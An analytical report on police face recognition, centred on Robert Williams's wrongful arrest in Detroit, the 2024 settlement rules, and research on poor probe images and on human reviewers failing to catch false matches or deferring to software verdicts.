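Bussa showed Johnston the current licence photograph instead of the expired one, but using a different photograph of the suspect does not solve the problem, because it shows the same face. Hiding the suspect's identity from the officer who runs the line-up prevents hints, but it does not make the suspect look less like the culprit. Police could choose the other people in the line-up from the same candidate list, so that the witness had to choose among several look-alikes. This would be a harder and more informative test, but it might confuse a witness who remembered the culprit well.

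A practical test is to remove the match and any evidence that only repeats the resemblance, then see what is left. No evidence against Williams would have remained. The ACLU adds that police suspected the same thief of stealing from other shops and had a number plate from those thefts, which they could not connect to Williams.

Evidence can pass this test even if police would never have looked for it without the match. If phone records had placed Williams's phone in the shop during the theft, they would have been strong evidence, because his appearance doesn't affect where his phone is. Weak evidence needs more care, such as the Shinola watch Williams owned, a gift from his employer. If police had searched his house and found it, they might have thought it confirmed the match, although plenty of innocent people in Detroit own one.

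### The 2024 settlement

Detroit paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The city also agreed to new rules, which are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the police may not weaken its main protections before then.

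**Arrests.** Police may not arrest someone or request a warrant based on a match alone, or on a match and a line-up together. They also need independent, reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone data. Two commanding officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing. The line-up rule is the most important change, because Bussa had failed to conclude for himself that a match and a line-up were not enough.

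Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that there is reliable evidence against the suspect apart from the match. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, which would have excluded Johnston. An officer who does not know who the suspect is shows the photographs one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search. The police must also record the procedure on video where possible and note how confident the witness is. They may not use a photograph that came from a face search, or fill the other places with people who look too much like the suspect. Because the police cannot fill the line-up with look-alikes from the candidate list, protection against a mistaken identification has to come mainly from the requirement for prior evidence.

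Police may run face recognition searches only for suspects in violent crimes and serious home invasions, and examiners must reject unsuitable images. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead. The report to the detective must list the defects of the probe image, the date of the matching photograph, and the number and dates of any other photographs of the same person in the database. A detective in Bussa's position would learn that a newer photograph existed. The report must also state that every result is false if the suspect's photograph is not in the database, and it must accompany any warrant request. The standard form records how many candidates the search produced, but has no space for the chosen candidate's rank or score.

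New detectives must learn how face searches work, what makes an image unreliable and what the rules require. The police had a year to give the precinct detectives and supervisors who use the technology further training on the databases, the examiner's method and the higher error rates for people with darker skin. All sworn officers receive yearly training on the two policies. Officers who ask for a search must affirm that they have completed the training. The agreement specifies the topics and deadlines but does not require a test of whether officers have understood the material.

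The police had 180 days to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant had followed a match. For each case, they had to record any independent evidence and tell prosecutors if there was none. This is the same test of removing the match, applied to old cases. The audit relies on the police to judge their own evidence, and the agreement does not require them to publish the results.

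### From 136 searches to nine

Detroit police ran 136 face searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, which draws on local reporting by BridgeDetroit. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead.

The restriction to violent crimes and home invasions cannot explain this decline, because the police had adopted it in 2019. The settlement cannot explain all of it, because the number was already falling before 2024. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reports that police had changed their policies after another wrongful arrest, in 2023. The department has also spent nothing on its own facial recognition software since 2022 and can use the state police's instead, which may have made searching less convenient.

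Officers may have become better at judging which images are worth searching. If so, a larger share of the remaining searches would probably produce leads, yet only one in nine did. But stricter examiners would also reject doubtful candidates they once would have forwarded, which would reduce the number of leads. Nine searches are too few to tell, because a true success rate anywhere from less than 1% to nearly half could plausibly have produced one lead.

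Deterring officers from requesting searches would have the same effect on the totals. Under the new policy, breaking the facial recognition rules is major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. An officer who requests a search must also expect review by two examiners and a supervisor, and by two commanders if he wants to make an arrest. He might reasonably decide not to submit a blurred image, but he might also hold back a good one.

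Some investigations have probably suffered. Detroit has thousands of violent crimes a year, and a few must leave a usable picture of an unknown suspect. If one search in nine had also produced a lead in 2023, the 91 searches that police no longer run would have produced about ten more leads a year. Some of those leads would have been wrong, and police might have solved some of the cases by other means. A count of the requests that examiners refused, with the reasons for refusal, would help to distinguish good judgement from fear of the rules.

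Police leaders have presented the rules as a way to use the technology safely. The department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that after the Williams case it had created a facial recognition policy with three independent sign-offs. James Craig, the police chief at the time of the arrest, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. He also estimated that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it by itself. He gave no evidence that this was a measured error rate, but the estimate implies that he thought human checks were indispensable.

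Civil-liberties groups are more inclined to welcome the fall in use. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the rules the best in the country for police who insist on using a technology it considers "deeply problematic". Williams said he would prefer the police not to use it at all. His lawyer Phil Mayor, quoted by the criminal justice association NCJA, accepted that police could still take a lead from it and then do "old-fashioned police work". Victoria Camille, a member of the civilian board that oversees the police, thought it was good that they hardly used the technology and wanted it to remain a last resort.

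Fewer searches will prevent some wrongful arrests whether or not officers' judgement has improved. The 100 searches of 2023 led to one publicly known wrongful arrest. At the same rate, nine searches a year would lead to one about every eleven years. A few years without a new case would therefore be little evidence of what Detroit's officers now understand.

### Other known wrongful arrests

Detroit police are known to have wrongfully arrested two other people after false matches. They misidentified Michael Oliver in 2019. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, on suspicion of robbery and carjacking, and held her for 11 hours. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* blames a "rigged lineup" in all three Detroit cases.

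Woodruff's arrest is harder for the police to explain, because robbery and carjacking fell within the limits of the 2019 policy and the department already required a second examiner to review each match. But a second examiner offers little protection against a close look-alike. The ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver* describes the brief the group filed in her lawsuit, arguing that the false match tainted the investigation and that the police never had probable cause.

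All three were Black. Many algorithms produce more false matches for people with darker skin, although the most accurate ones now show very small differences. Three cases in a mostly Black city are too few to show how much this contributed.

Eurasia Review reports that the ACLU has counted fourteen such arrests nationally. The count includes only cases that have become public, and many may never do so. Robert Williams found out about the search because a detective showed him the report during questioning. Someone who never sees such a report may know that the police arrested the wrong person but not learn why. The count also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has a reliable total of the searches American police run.

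## What poor images do to software and to reviewers

Detroit's rules require examiners to reject unsuitable images but leave them to decide what is unsuitable. In Robert Williams's case, the state police searched with an image they had rated poor. An examiner deciding whether to search needs to know how an image's faults affect both the software's scores and her own judgement, because software and people fail at different points.

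### Seven kinds of damage

In the NIST presentation *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) calls the conditions under which the software should work the "capture envelope". An image can fall outside this envelope in several ways.

Low resolution removes detail permanently. Enlarging a face from 20 pixels wide to the 112 that a neural network takes as input adds no information. The usual measure of a face's resolution is the number of pixels between the pupils. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) cites guidance from OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, that software typically works better when this number is 64 to 128. In surveillance footage the whole face may be only 16 to 32 pixels across.

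Blur from movement or poor focus smears each point of the face into its neighbours. A blurred picture can have plenty of pixels, so a rule based only on pixel count will let it through.

Video recorders compress footage to save space by discarding fine detail. In an experiment that Merino and colleagues summarise, Keval and Sasse showed 80 untrained people security stills saved at four levels of compression. Accuracy fell by roughly 6% to 18% as video quality fell. When the eyes and mouth were unclear, people relied on the outer parts of the head, such as the hair, which a suspect can change quickly.

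Bad lighting can cause both misses and false matches. Misses increase when one photograph is much brighter than the other, or when both are badly exposed, according to *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025). False matches increase when two strangers' photographs share the same fault. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022), strong overexposure of both pictures raised the false match rate for white men by 166% with an open algorithm and by 73% with a commercial one. For Black men, strong underexposure of both pictures raised it by 24% and 50% respectively. This is probably because extreme exposure removes the detail that distinguishes one face from another.

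A turned head hides part of the face and changes the apparent distances between the visible features. Grother sets a limit of about five degrees to the side, up or down, and shows that misses and false matches both increase as the head turns.

The effect of covering part of the face is easy to underestimate, because a sharp photograph of someone in sunglasses still looks like a good photograph. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) found that sunglasses reduced accuracy about as much as heavy blur or shrinking the probe to 37 by 37 pixels. Faults also combine. With both sunglasses and blur, one algorithm ranked a stranger first in 4.5% of searches for white women.

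Unlike the other faults, ageing can lower the true person's score even when both photographs are excellent, because his face has changed. Grother compares two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but two from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. He still lists long-term ageing among the remaining errors.

### How a miss becomes a false lead

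Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, blurred or shrank mugshots and used them as probes in searches with three open algorithms. Everyone they searched for had a photograph in the gallery. As the probes got worse, the true person's score fell steadily, but the most similar stranger's score hardly changed, because a stranger has little genuine resemblance to the person in the probe for blur to remove.

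At some point the two scores cross. With invented scores, and a threshold of 0.50 where the agency uses one, the effect looks like this:

| Probe image | True person's score | Best stranger's score | Result with a threshold | First candidate without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.80 | 0.42 | True person | True person |
| Badly blurred | 0.38 | 0.41 | Nobody | Stranger |

With a threshold, the blurred image causes a miss, so police lose a lead but do not investigate an innocent person. Without a threshold, as in most criminal investigations, the same miss puts a stranger at the top of the list, and the reviewer cannot tell from the list that the true person's score has dropped sharply. With ArcFace, one of the three algorithms, this happened in more than 1% of searches for women at the strongest blur, and in more than 10% when the probe was 28 by 28 pixels.

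An agency cannot solve this simply by adding a threshold. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold on good mugshots, and with it the software found about 99% of the people who were in the gallery. When they shrank the probes to 14 by 14 pixels, or about five pixels between the eyes, the same threshold found between 0.6% and 1.7% of them. A lower threshold found more, but even with the best one for each gallery at this quality, which no police force could choose in practice, 16% to 34% of the accepted searches for people in the gallery returned the wrong person.

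They got better results by ignoring the scores and looking for agreement. They ran each search through ten separately trained versions of one algorithm and accepted a candidate only if all ten ranked him first. Every version should rank the true person first, but the strangers they rank highly tend to differ. On the worst images, this method accepted a candidate in only 28% to 46% of searches for people in the gallery, but at least 97% of those candidates were the right person.

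That 97% leaves out searches for people who were not in the gallery, and the method wrongly accepted about 2% of those. If only one search in ten is for someone in the gallery, these mistakes could make up nearly 40% of everything the method accepts. Agreement between fewer versions is weaker evidence. On the worst images, two versions agreed on the same stranger in about a quarter of searches for people who were not in the gallery. The tests used artificially damaged mugshots of Black men and galleries of at most 13,000 people. A gallery of millions would contain more close look-alikes for all ten versions to agree on.

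A false lead can then mislead a witness. Argueta and Bowyer (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, put look-alikes from galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images into photo line-ups. As the gallery grew, witnesses made more wrong identifications and were more confident in them. This experiment supports Detroit's rule that a match and a line-up together do not justify an arrest.

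### An experiment with synthetic faces

Real surveillance images usually have several faults at once, which makes it hard to attribute an error to any one of them. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) avoided this problem by using StyleGAN3 to generate 50,000 faces of people who do not exist. In each run, they drew a gallery of 167 faces, chosen to resemble the US population by race and sex, and 167 probes, 83 of which showed someone in the gallery. They altered one quality of the probes at a time and searched with DeepFace, a free software package, using ArcFace and its recommended threshold. They repeated this 256 times.

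| Change to the probe | False matches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| More blur or lower resolution | Fell as the image got worse | Rose the most |
| Low contrast or excessive brightness | Could be numerous | Rose less |
| Turned head | Fewer than with other changes | Rose |

False matches were generally most common when the probe image was close to its original quality. The highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest false match rate. Black people, especially Black women, had more false matches in many conditions, and white men often had the fewest, but these gaps narrowed as the images got worse. Asian and Black women generally had more misses, and those gaps widened as image quality fell.

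In their discussion, Cuellar and colleagues say that both kinds of error rise with degradation, but their own results for false matches contradict this. Degradation lowers every score, so some strangers who would otherwise have passed a fixed threshold no longer do, which explains the results. This does not help when police use a candidate list without a threshold. There, the extra misses would instead put more strangers at the top of the list, especially in searches for the women whom the software missed most often.

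The experiment is a good guide to which faults matter most, but a poor source of error rates for police work. Each true match was an altered copy of the gallery picture, so the test left out ageing, different cameras and new haircuts, and real miss rates are probably higher. A gallery of 167 also contains very few look-alikes. Police mostly use commercial algorithms, which can react differently to the same fault, as the lighting results showed. The researchers also forced DeepFace to process images in which it could not detect a face, which a police system might reject.

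Some of the demographic gaps may come from the generator. The labelling software classified only 5% of the usable synthetic faces as Black. If the generator was trained on few Black faces, it may have produced Black faces that were too similar to one another, and any algorithm would then confuse them more often. However, the direction of the gaps agrees with earlier research on real faces.

Cuellar and colleagues also argue that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even in the worst conditions they tested. Their comparison uses a false positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition. That rate comes from comparing pairs of high-quality photographs, so it is weak evidence of how often a search with a poor photograph would return a false match.

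### From the laboratory to real images

The evidence on whether poor images make false matches more common varies with the fault and the algorithm. False matches fell in the synthetic experiment, while Bhatta and colleagues found that scores between strangers barely changed. Grother, however, warns that extreme damage can raise these scores, and shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels receiving a high score against a stranger. Neural networks can behave unpredictably with pictures unlike those they were trained on, and he recommends keeping such pictures out of the software.

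Poor images lower overall accuracy. In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) simulated forensic searches with real and synthetic faces. The accuracy of two popular systems, reported as above 95%, fell to as low as 65%. Pangelinan and colleagues cite tests in which more than 20% of searches with poor images produced a false match.

The best algorithms have improved a lot, though. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched with other photographs from his life. In the 2026 version of this test, searches with photographs in deep shadow and in full profile returned his portrait first, with a high score. The failures included one photograph for which no algorithm listed him in the top 50. The test covers only one man, who knew he was in the gallery, so it can't show how often such results occur.

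According to Grother, a face search will succeed if the agency uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, his photograph there is not too old, and the probe image is unaltered and has only limited faults. He allows for exceptions, such as twins. An agency can check which algorithm it uses and how old its photographs are, but it usually cannot know whether an unidentified thief is in the database. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) looks for evidence of this in the rest of the search results. If the top candidate has several photographs in the gallery and his other photographs rank far down the list, he may well be the wrong person.

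### Experts become more cautious

Specialists draw weaker conclusions from poor images. Norell, Läthén and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Image Quality and Forensic Expertise in Facial Image Comparisons*, gave 30 pairs of pictures to 17 forensic experts and 50 students. Each pair had a studio photograph and a surveillance image at one of three resolutions. Participants rated how strongly each pair supported the conclusion that the pictures showed the same person or different people, on a scale from −4 to +4.

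The experts made significantly fewer errors than the students. Merino and colleagues report that the experts' ratings became less certain as the images got worse, particularly when both pictures showed the same person. This caution was justified, because their accuracy fell from 94–99% on the best images to 45–54% on the worst. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* likewise notes that examiners' expertise shows most clearly on high-quality images.

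A cautious rating helps only if it reaches the detective. An expert who would choose +1 on a nine-point scale may have to choose between "lead" and "no lead" on a police form. If the expert chooses "lead", the detective will see the same word as for a +4.

Untrained people show much less caution. Merino and colleagues asked 100 students and university staff to compare 320 pairs of mugshots in which one picture had reduced resolution. Participants had 15 seconds for each pair and could answer "unsure". The researchers tested ArcFace on the same pairs.

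| Pixels between the eyes | People correct | People's average certainty | ArcFace correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

When resolution fell from 30 pixels to 10, people's accuracy dropped by more than 15 points, to chance, but their certainty dropped by only about two points. At five pixels they did worse than chance, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately chosen strangers who looked alike and dissimilar photographs of the same person, and because "unsure" answers seem to have counted as wrong. The difficult pairs may also explain why people got only two-thirds right even at 30 pixels.

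The row for 10 pixels is the most worrying for an agency that relies on human review. The software still got useful results from these images, but the people meant to catch its mistakes could not. The software's 95% does not apply to a list of close look-alikes from a gallery of millions, and at this resolution the reviewer has almost nothing to tell them apart by. Trained examiners would probably do better, but this experiment did not include any.

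### Edited and substituted faces

Some police have responded to a poor image by replacing it. In April 2017 a New York shop camera filmed a man reportedly stealing beer. His face was pixelated and partly hidden, and a search produced no useful candidates. A detective in the city's face recognition unit thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the police searched with a clear photograph of Harrelson. They picked someone from the results, and officers eventually made an arrest. The unit presented the case in 2018 as an example of its methods. It had also searched with a photograph of a professional basketball player.

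Other examples in the unit's presentations and files involved editing. Detectives covered a suspect's open mouth with the lips of a model they found through Google. They replaced closed eyes with open ones, copied half a face to make the other half, and drew in a missing cheek and chin. In one case they merged photographs of two people.

Face recognition software cannot distinguish the pixels a camera recorded from pixels added later. If a detective replaces a thief's open mouth with a model's closed one, people in the gallery whose mouths resemble the model's will score higher, although nobody knows what the thief's mouth looks like closed. The score measures resemblance to a face that may belong to nobody. A reviewer who compares the candidate with the edited picture will make the same mistake by counting the model's lips as a point of agreement. She has to compare the candidate with the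 original, even though it was too poor to search with.

Substituting a celebrity's photo is worse, because no part of the probe comes from the culprit. The same photo of Woody Harrelson would have returned the same people for any crime. The only link between the candidate and the theft was a detective's impression of a pixelated face, which he used first to choose the actor and then to choose the candidate.

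Police can reasonably treat the name as a lead rather than evidence, as they might an anonymous tip, if they give it no more weight than the impression behind it. But the words "facial recognition match" suggest that it deserves much more. In another New York case, officers texted a witness a single photograph from a face search and asked whether this was the man. The witness's answer was the only confirmation they had before making an arrest.

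Some edits are acceptable. Cropping a picture or brightening all of it uses only what the camera recorded, though it can't recover lost detail. Software that turns a face towards the camera is harder to judge, because it estimates the hidden side partly from an average face.

Official guidance has become stricter since then. In 2021 the Major Cities Chiefs Association, a group of US police leaders, published guidelines that call for an expert to decide whether an image is suitable before anyone searches with it. According to Cuellar and colleagues, by early 2025 fifteen US states had laws on police face recognition, and courts had begun to require disclosure when a search produced a lead. Disclosure can reveal that an image was edited only if the police keep the original and hand over both versions. The chiefs' guidelines are advice, and Detroit's rules apply only in Detroit, so what detectives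 may do to a probe image still depends on where they work.

There is also less reason to edit an image than in 2017, because the best algorithms can now often match a face in profile without anyone filling in the hidden half.

### Questions to ask before a search

A reviewer can settle most of these before she sees a single candidate:

- Does the picture show the culprit, and is it the original? King (2023) describes a probe that police took from a scan of a fake driving licence left at a crime scene. Whoever dropped the licence need not be the person in its photograph.
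- Is there a better frame? Two seconds of video may contain fifty, and one of them may catch the face turned towards the light.
- How many pixels are there between the eyes, and how does this agency's software perform at that resolution? Bhatta and colleagues suggest that tests like theirs could set minimum standards for a particular algorithm and gallery.
- What is covered, blurred, overexposed or turned away? Two moderate faults may do more harm than one obvious one.
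- Which features can she describe now? If she writes them down before the search, she can't later borrow them from a candidate's clear photograph, as the FBI's examiner did with Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint.
- Could those features rule out someone who looks very like the culprit?

The best test of whether a reviewer should refuse an image is whether it shows enough detail to tell the culprit from a look-alike. Without that detail, her review can't be useful. She should also refuse an image if the face has been substituted or includes another person's features.

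Refusing to run a search on a poor image can mean missing the right person, because good software can find that person even when the image is too poor for a human reviewer to judge. A serious crime with no other leads may justify the search. The report to the investigator should then state that nobody could check the match by eye.

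## Experiments on whether reviewers catch false matches

Even with a sharp photograph, a reviewer may be unable to tell the culprit from a look-alike. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They showed 801 volunteers, none trained in comparing faces, good photographs of strangers whom commercial software had wrongly matched. The volunteers rejected most of these false matches but did worst on those that would pass a strict threshold.

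### How the researchers chose the pairs

The researchers started with 2,290 photographs of 2,087 people, all facing the camera with neutral expressions in even light. They ran the photographs through four commercial algorithms and left out comparisons between twins. Each algorithm scores on its own scale, so the researchers converted the scores to false match rates. For each algorithm, they found the score that one in 1,000 comparisons between strangers exceeds, and did the same for one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million.

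These four scores divide the false matches into three bands. A pair of strangers in the least strict band would match at a threshold of one in 1,000 but not at one in 10,000. A pair in the strictest band would still match at one in 100,000.

The researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers from each band, with one substitution so that nobody appeared twice in a set. They added three true matches whose photos were taken on different days, choosing the lowest-scoring ones that still cleared the one-in-a-million threshold. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from a single algorithm, and about 200 volunteers judged each set. They answered on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person", with no time limit. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

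| Band (false match rate) | False matches accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

(The 10% follows from the other two figures in its row.) The volunteers also accepted only 67% of the true matches.

### Sensitivity and response bias

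Catching 79% of the hardest false matches doesn't by itself show that a reviewer can tell true matches from false ones, because a reviewer who answered "different" every time would catch all of them and also reject every true match. To judge a reviewer fairly, a tester has to measure this ability separately from any tendency to favour one answer.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, does this. It assumes that the viewer forms an impression of how similar each pair is, that true matches seem more similar on average, and that she answers "same" when the impression exceeds her threshold. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the average impressions for true and false matches, in standard deviations. Response bias (c) is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between those two averages.

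If H is the share of true matches she accepts and F is the share of false matches she accepts, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In the least strict band, H was 0.67 and F was 0.085, which gives z(H) = 0.44 and z(F) = −1.37. Sensitivity (d′) is therefore 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81, where zero would mean guessing. Bias (c) is −(0.44 − 1.37)/2, or about 0.46, where a positive value means a leaning towards "different".

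The strictest band, with a score of 1.24, was considerably harder than the short forms of a standard face-matching test from Glasgow, on which people score between 1.64 and 1.75. The test's designers used human ratings to find difficult pairs.

Edakoth and colleagues interpret the fall in c as a less cautious standard for the strictest band. This is hard to accept, because the volunteers saw the pairs in random order and didn't know which band each came from. A simpler explanation is that false matches in that band look more like true ones, which shifts the midpoint between the two towards the true ones and lowers c even if the reviewer's standard stays the same.

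### What a stricter threshold leaves behind

The share of false matches that reviewers accept differs between bands because people and software don't make their mistakes independently. A resemblance strong enough to cause a false match in a good algorithm often fools a person too. To estimate how often a false match gets past both, an agency has to multiply the software's false match rate by the share of that software's false matches that reviewers accept.

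Here is the calculation for a million comparisons between strangers. It is an illustration and not a measurement.

| Threshold | False matches by the software | Share reviewers accept | False matches left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.5% | 85 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 21% | 2 |

Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings increase the risk in high-security uses such as policing. If risk means the number of innocent people wrongly matched by both the software and the reviewer, their figures show that strict settings reduce it. Moving from the loosest threshold in the table to the strictest removes 99% of the software's false matches, and the reviewers' poorer performance on the remainder offsets very little of that reduction. Reviewers do worse because a higher threshold removes the easy errors and leaves the hard ones, not because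 it makes any pair of faces harder to tell apart. The software would have let those hard errors through at the lower threshold too.

The multiplication gives slightly too few errors, because a threshold of one in 1,000 also lets through the harder pairs from the stricter bands. Adding up the errors band by band raises the 85 to about 89 and the 2 to at most 3, so the strict setting still leaves roughly a thirtieth as many errors as the looser one.

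The warning is more useful as advice about what to expect from review. An agency whose reviewers catch nine in ten false matches might tighten the threshold and assume they still catch nine in ten. Suppose that half of the matches sent for review are wrong. If the false ones resemble those in the least strict band, a match that a reviewer accepts is right 89% of the time (0.67 out of 0.755). If they resemble those in the strictest band, it is right only 76% of the time (0.67 out of 0.88), so her acceptance is weaker evidence even though she has been just as careful.

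Developers should therefore choose a threshold by estimating the errors that remain after review, based on how often reviewers accept false matches at that threshold. This matters more for large galleries. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, a search of 10 million people returns about 100 false matches, and a reviewer who judged each separately would accept about 21 of them. Agencies with galleries of that size need much stricter settings, which the experiment did not test. Its 2,087 people make about 2.2 million pairs, so only about two pairs of strangers per algorithm should score above the one-in-a-million threshold. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do even worse on pairs that score this high.

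The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches. The design probably exaggerates this share, because the true matches were the least similar ones available, three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, and every "not sure" counted as a rejection. But a threshold of one in a million would have sorted all 12 pairs correctly, since every true match scored higher than every false one. The researchers had arranged it that way, and it would not happen in a real search. Still, a developer who adds a reviewer to a strict system should count how many true matches the reviewer rejects, as well as how many false ones she catches.

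### Whether some algorithms suit reviewers better

The four algorithms were about equally accurate, missing no more than 1% of true matches at any of the settings. Reviewers did not find their errors equally easy to spot. These are the results for the strictest band, with acceptance rates worked out from the published sensitivity and bias:

| Algorithm | Sensitivity (d′) | False matches accepted |
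|---|---|---|
| D | 1.44 | 17% |
| A | 1.31 | 16% |
| B | 1.19 | 24% |
| C | 1.06 | 29% |

Volunteers accepted significantly fewer false matches from algorithms A and D than from B and C. The four algorithms did not differ significantly in the middle band.

Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms use more of the same facial features as people do. Such an algorithm will confuse people who also look alike to a reviewer. One that uses other features may confuse two people whom a reviewer can easily tell apart, so its mistakes are easier to catch. Based on these figures, algorithm C would have to make about 43% fewer false matches than algorithm D for the same number to remain after review. The researchers want agencies to consider this when they buy software. The main international standards for testing biometric systems cover the algorithm's accuracy but not human review of its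 results.

The idea is sensible, but the evidence for a difference between these products is weak. Each algorithm contributed only three pairs to each band, so even with two hundred volunteers, we can't tell how people would judge other pairs. A single pair of people who look unusually alike could account for much of algorithm C's poor result.

An agency could run a better test itself by giving its reviewers a few hundred false matches that each product makes on the agency's own photographs, at the threshold it intends to use. It should repeat the test when it upgrades the software. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier work showing that newer algorithms can make the reviewer's job harder. A better algorithm makes a stricter threshold practical, so the false matches that reach reviewers will probably be closer look-alikes than the ones they are used to.

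### How far the results apply to real reviews

The task was harder than real work because the researchers used the closest look-alikes in each band. Untrained people would therefore probably not do much worse than 8.5% and 21% with faces from those bands, and trained examiners would probably do better.

Other features made the task easier. The photographs were much better than a frame from a shop camera. The volunteers compared one pair at a time rather than working through a long list of candidates. Nine of the 12 pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged the volunteers to answer "different".

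When nearly everyone is who they claim to be, as in a passport queue, reviewers may lean towards "match" instead. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested this with 78 people. Participants leaned noticeably towards "match" when different-person pairs made up only 10% or 5% of the total instead of half. Their overall accuracy did not clearly change, but the 5% condition contained just two different-person pairs out of 40, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

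The volunteers in the Edakoth study also did not know what the software had concluded about any pair, whereas a working reviewer nearly always knows, if only because she can infer it from the pair being on her screen.

### Showing reviewers the verdict

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of a displayed verdict on 376 volunteers. They left out 33 who had misjudged photographs of celebrities. The rest compared 12 pairs of faces on paper, half of them true matches. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" on green or "different people" on orange, and believed it came from a computer or from another person. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

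| Label | False matches accepted | True matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

When software makes a false match, it labels the pair "same person". That label raised the share of false matches that volunteers accepted from 19% to 25%.

An earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann found a similar effect, and they thought labels might distract people from the faces. Distraction should make people worse at telling true matches from false ones, but Howard and colleagues found no reliable change in this ability (d′). Instead, the volunteers' decision criterion (c) shifted, so they needed less resemblance to answer "same" when the label agreed. The average rating moved by only 0.39 of a step on a seven-point scale, so the label mattered mainly when a volunteer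 was already near the middle of the scale.

Labels swayed the volunteers equally whether they were said to come from a person or a computer, although before the test 18% of those asked said they did not trust other people to identify someone, against 8% who did not trust computers. This is a problem for any agency that relies on a second reviewer who knows the first one's answer, as the FBI did in the Mayfield case.

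The same laboratory repeated the experiment in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022). Without masks, the gap in c between the two labels was 0.21, close to the original 0.22, but with only 51 people in that condition it was not statistically significant on its own. When the researchers drew a mask over one face in each pair, the volunteers relied more on the software, and the gap grew to 0.45. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, but they remained as certain of their answers as before, so they seem not to have noticed how the masks affected their judgments.

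In a second study with 497 people, also with masked faces, Barragan and colleagues stated how accurate the software was. The labels were in fact random, but the researchers said that they were right either 65% or 95% of the time. This table gives the share of false matches that volunteers accepted:

| Accuracy stated | Label "different people" | Label "same person" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 33% |
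| 65% | 24% | 29% |
| 95% | 21% | 32% |

The gap in c shrank to 0.16 and 0.25, and Barragan and colleagues conclude that making reviewers aware of software errors can reduce bias. The labels did have less influence, but most of the change is in the column for "different people", where volunteers accepted more false matches than before. In the column that corresponds to a real false match, they still accepted about three in ten. Knowing the software's error rate helped volunteers rely less on the labels, but it didn't help them identify which labels were wrong.

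Other laboratories have found similar results. Kokje and colleagues tested 94 participants, who were told that the software was right 95% of the time, told that it was right 70% of the time, or given no figure. Its real accuracy was about 93% throughout. The stated figure made no clear difference to participants' performance. When the software was wrong, they were less accurate than people who had no software.

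In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) told their 129 participants the true accuracy of the simulated software, 92.3%. Participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and answered, then saw the software's verdict and could change their answer. Overall, their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. On the few pairs that the software got wrong, accuracy fell by 31% to 45% relative to its earlier level, because people abandoned correct answers. They switched to the wrong verdict 33% of the time when they had been guessing, compared with 7% when they had felt certain.

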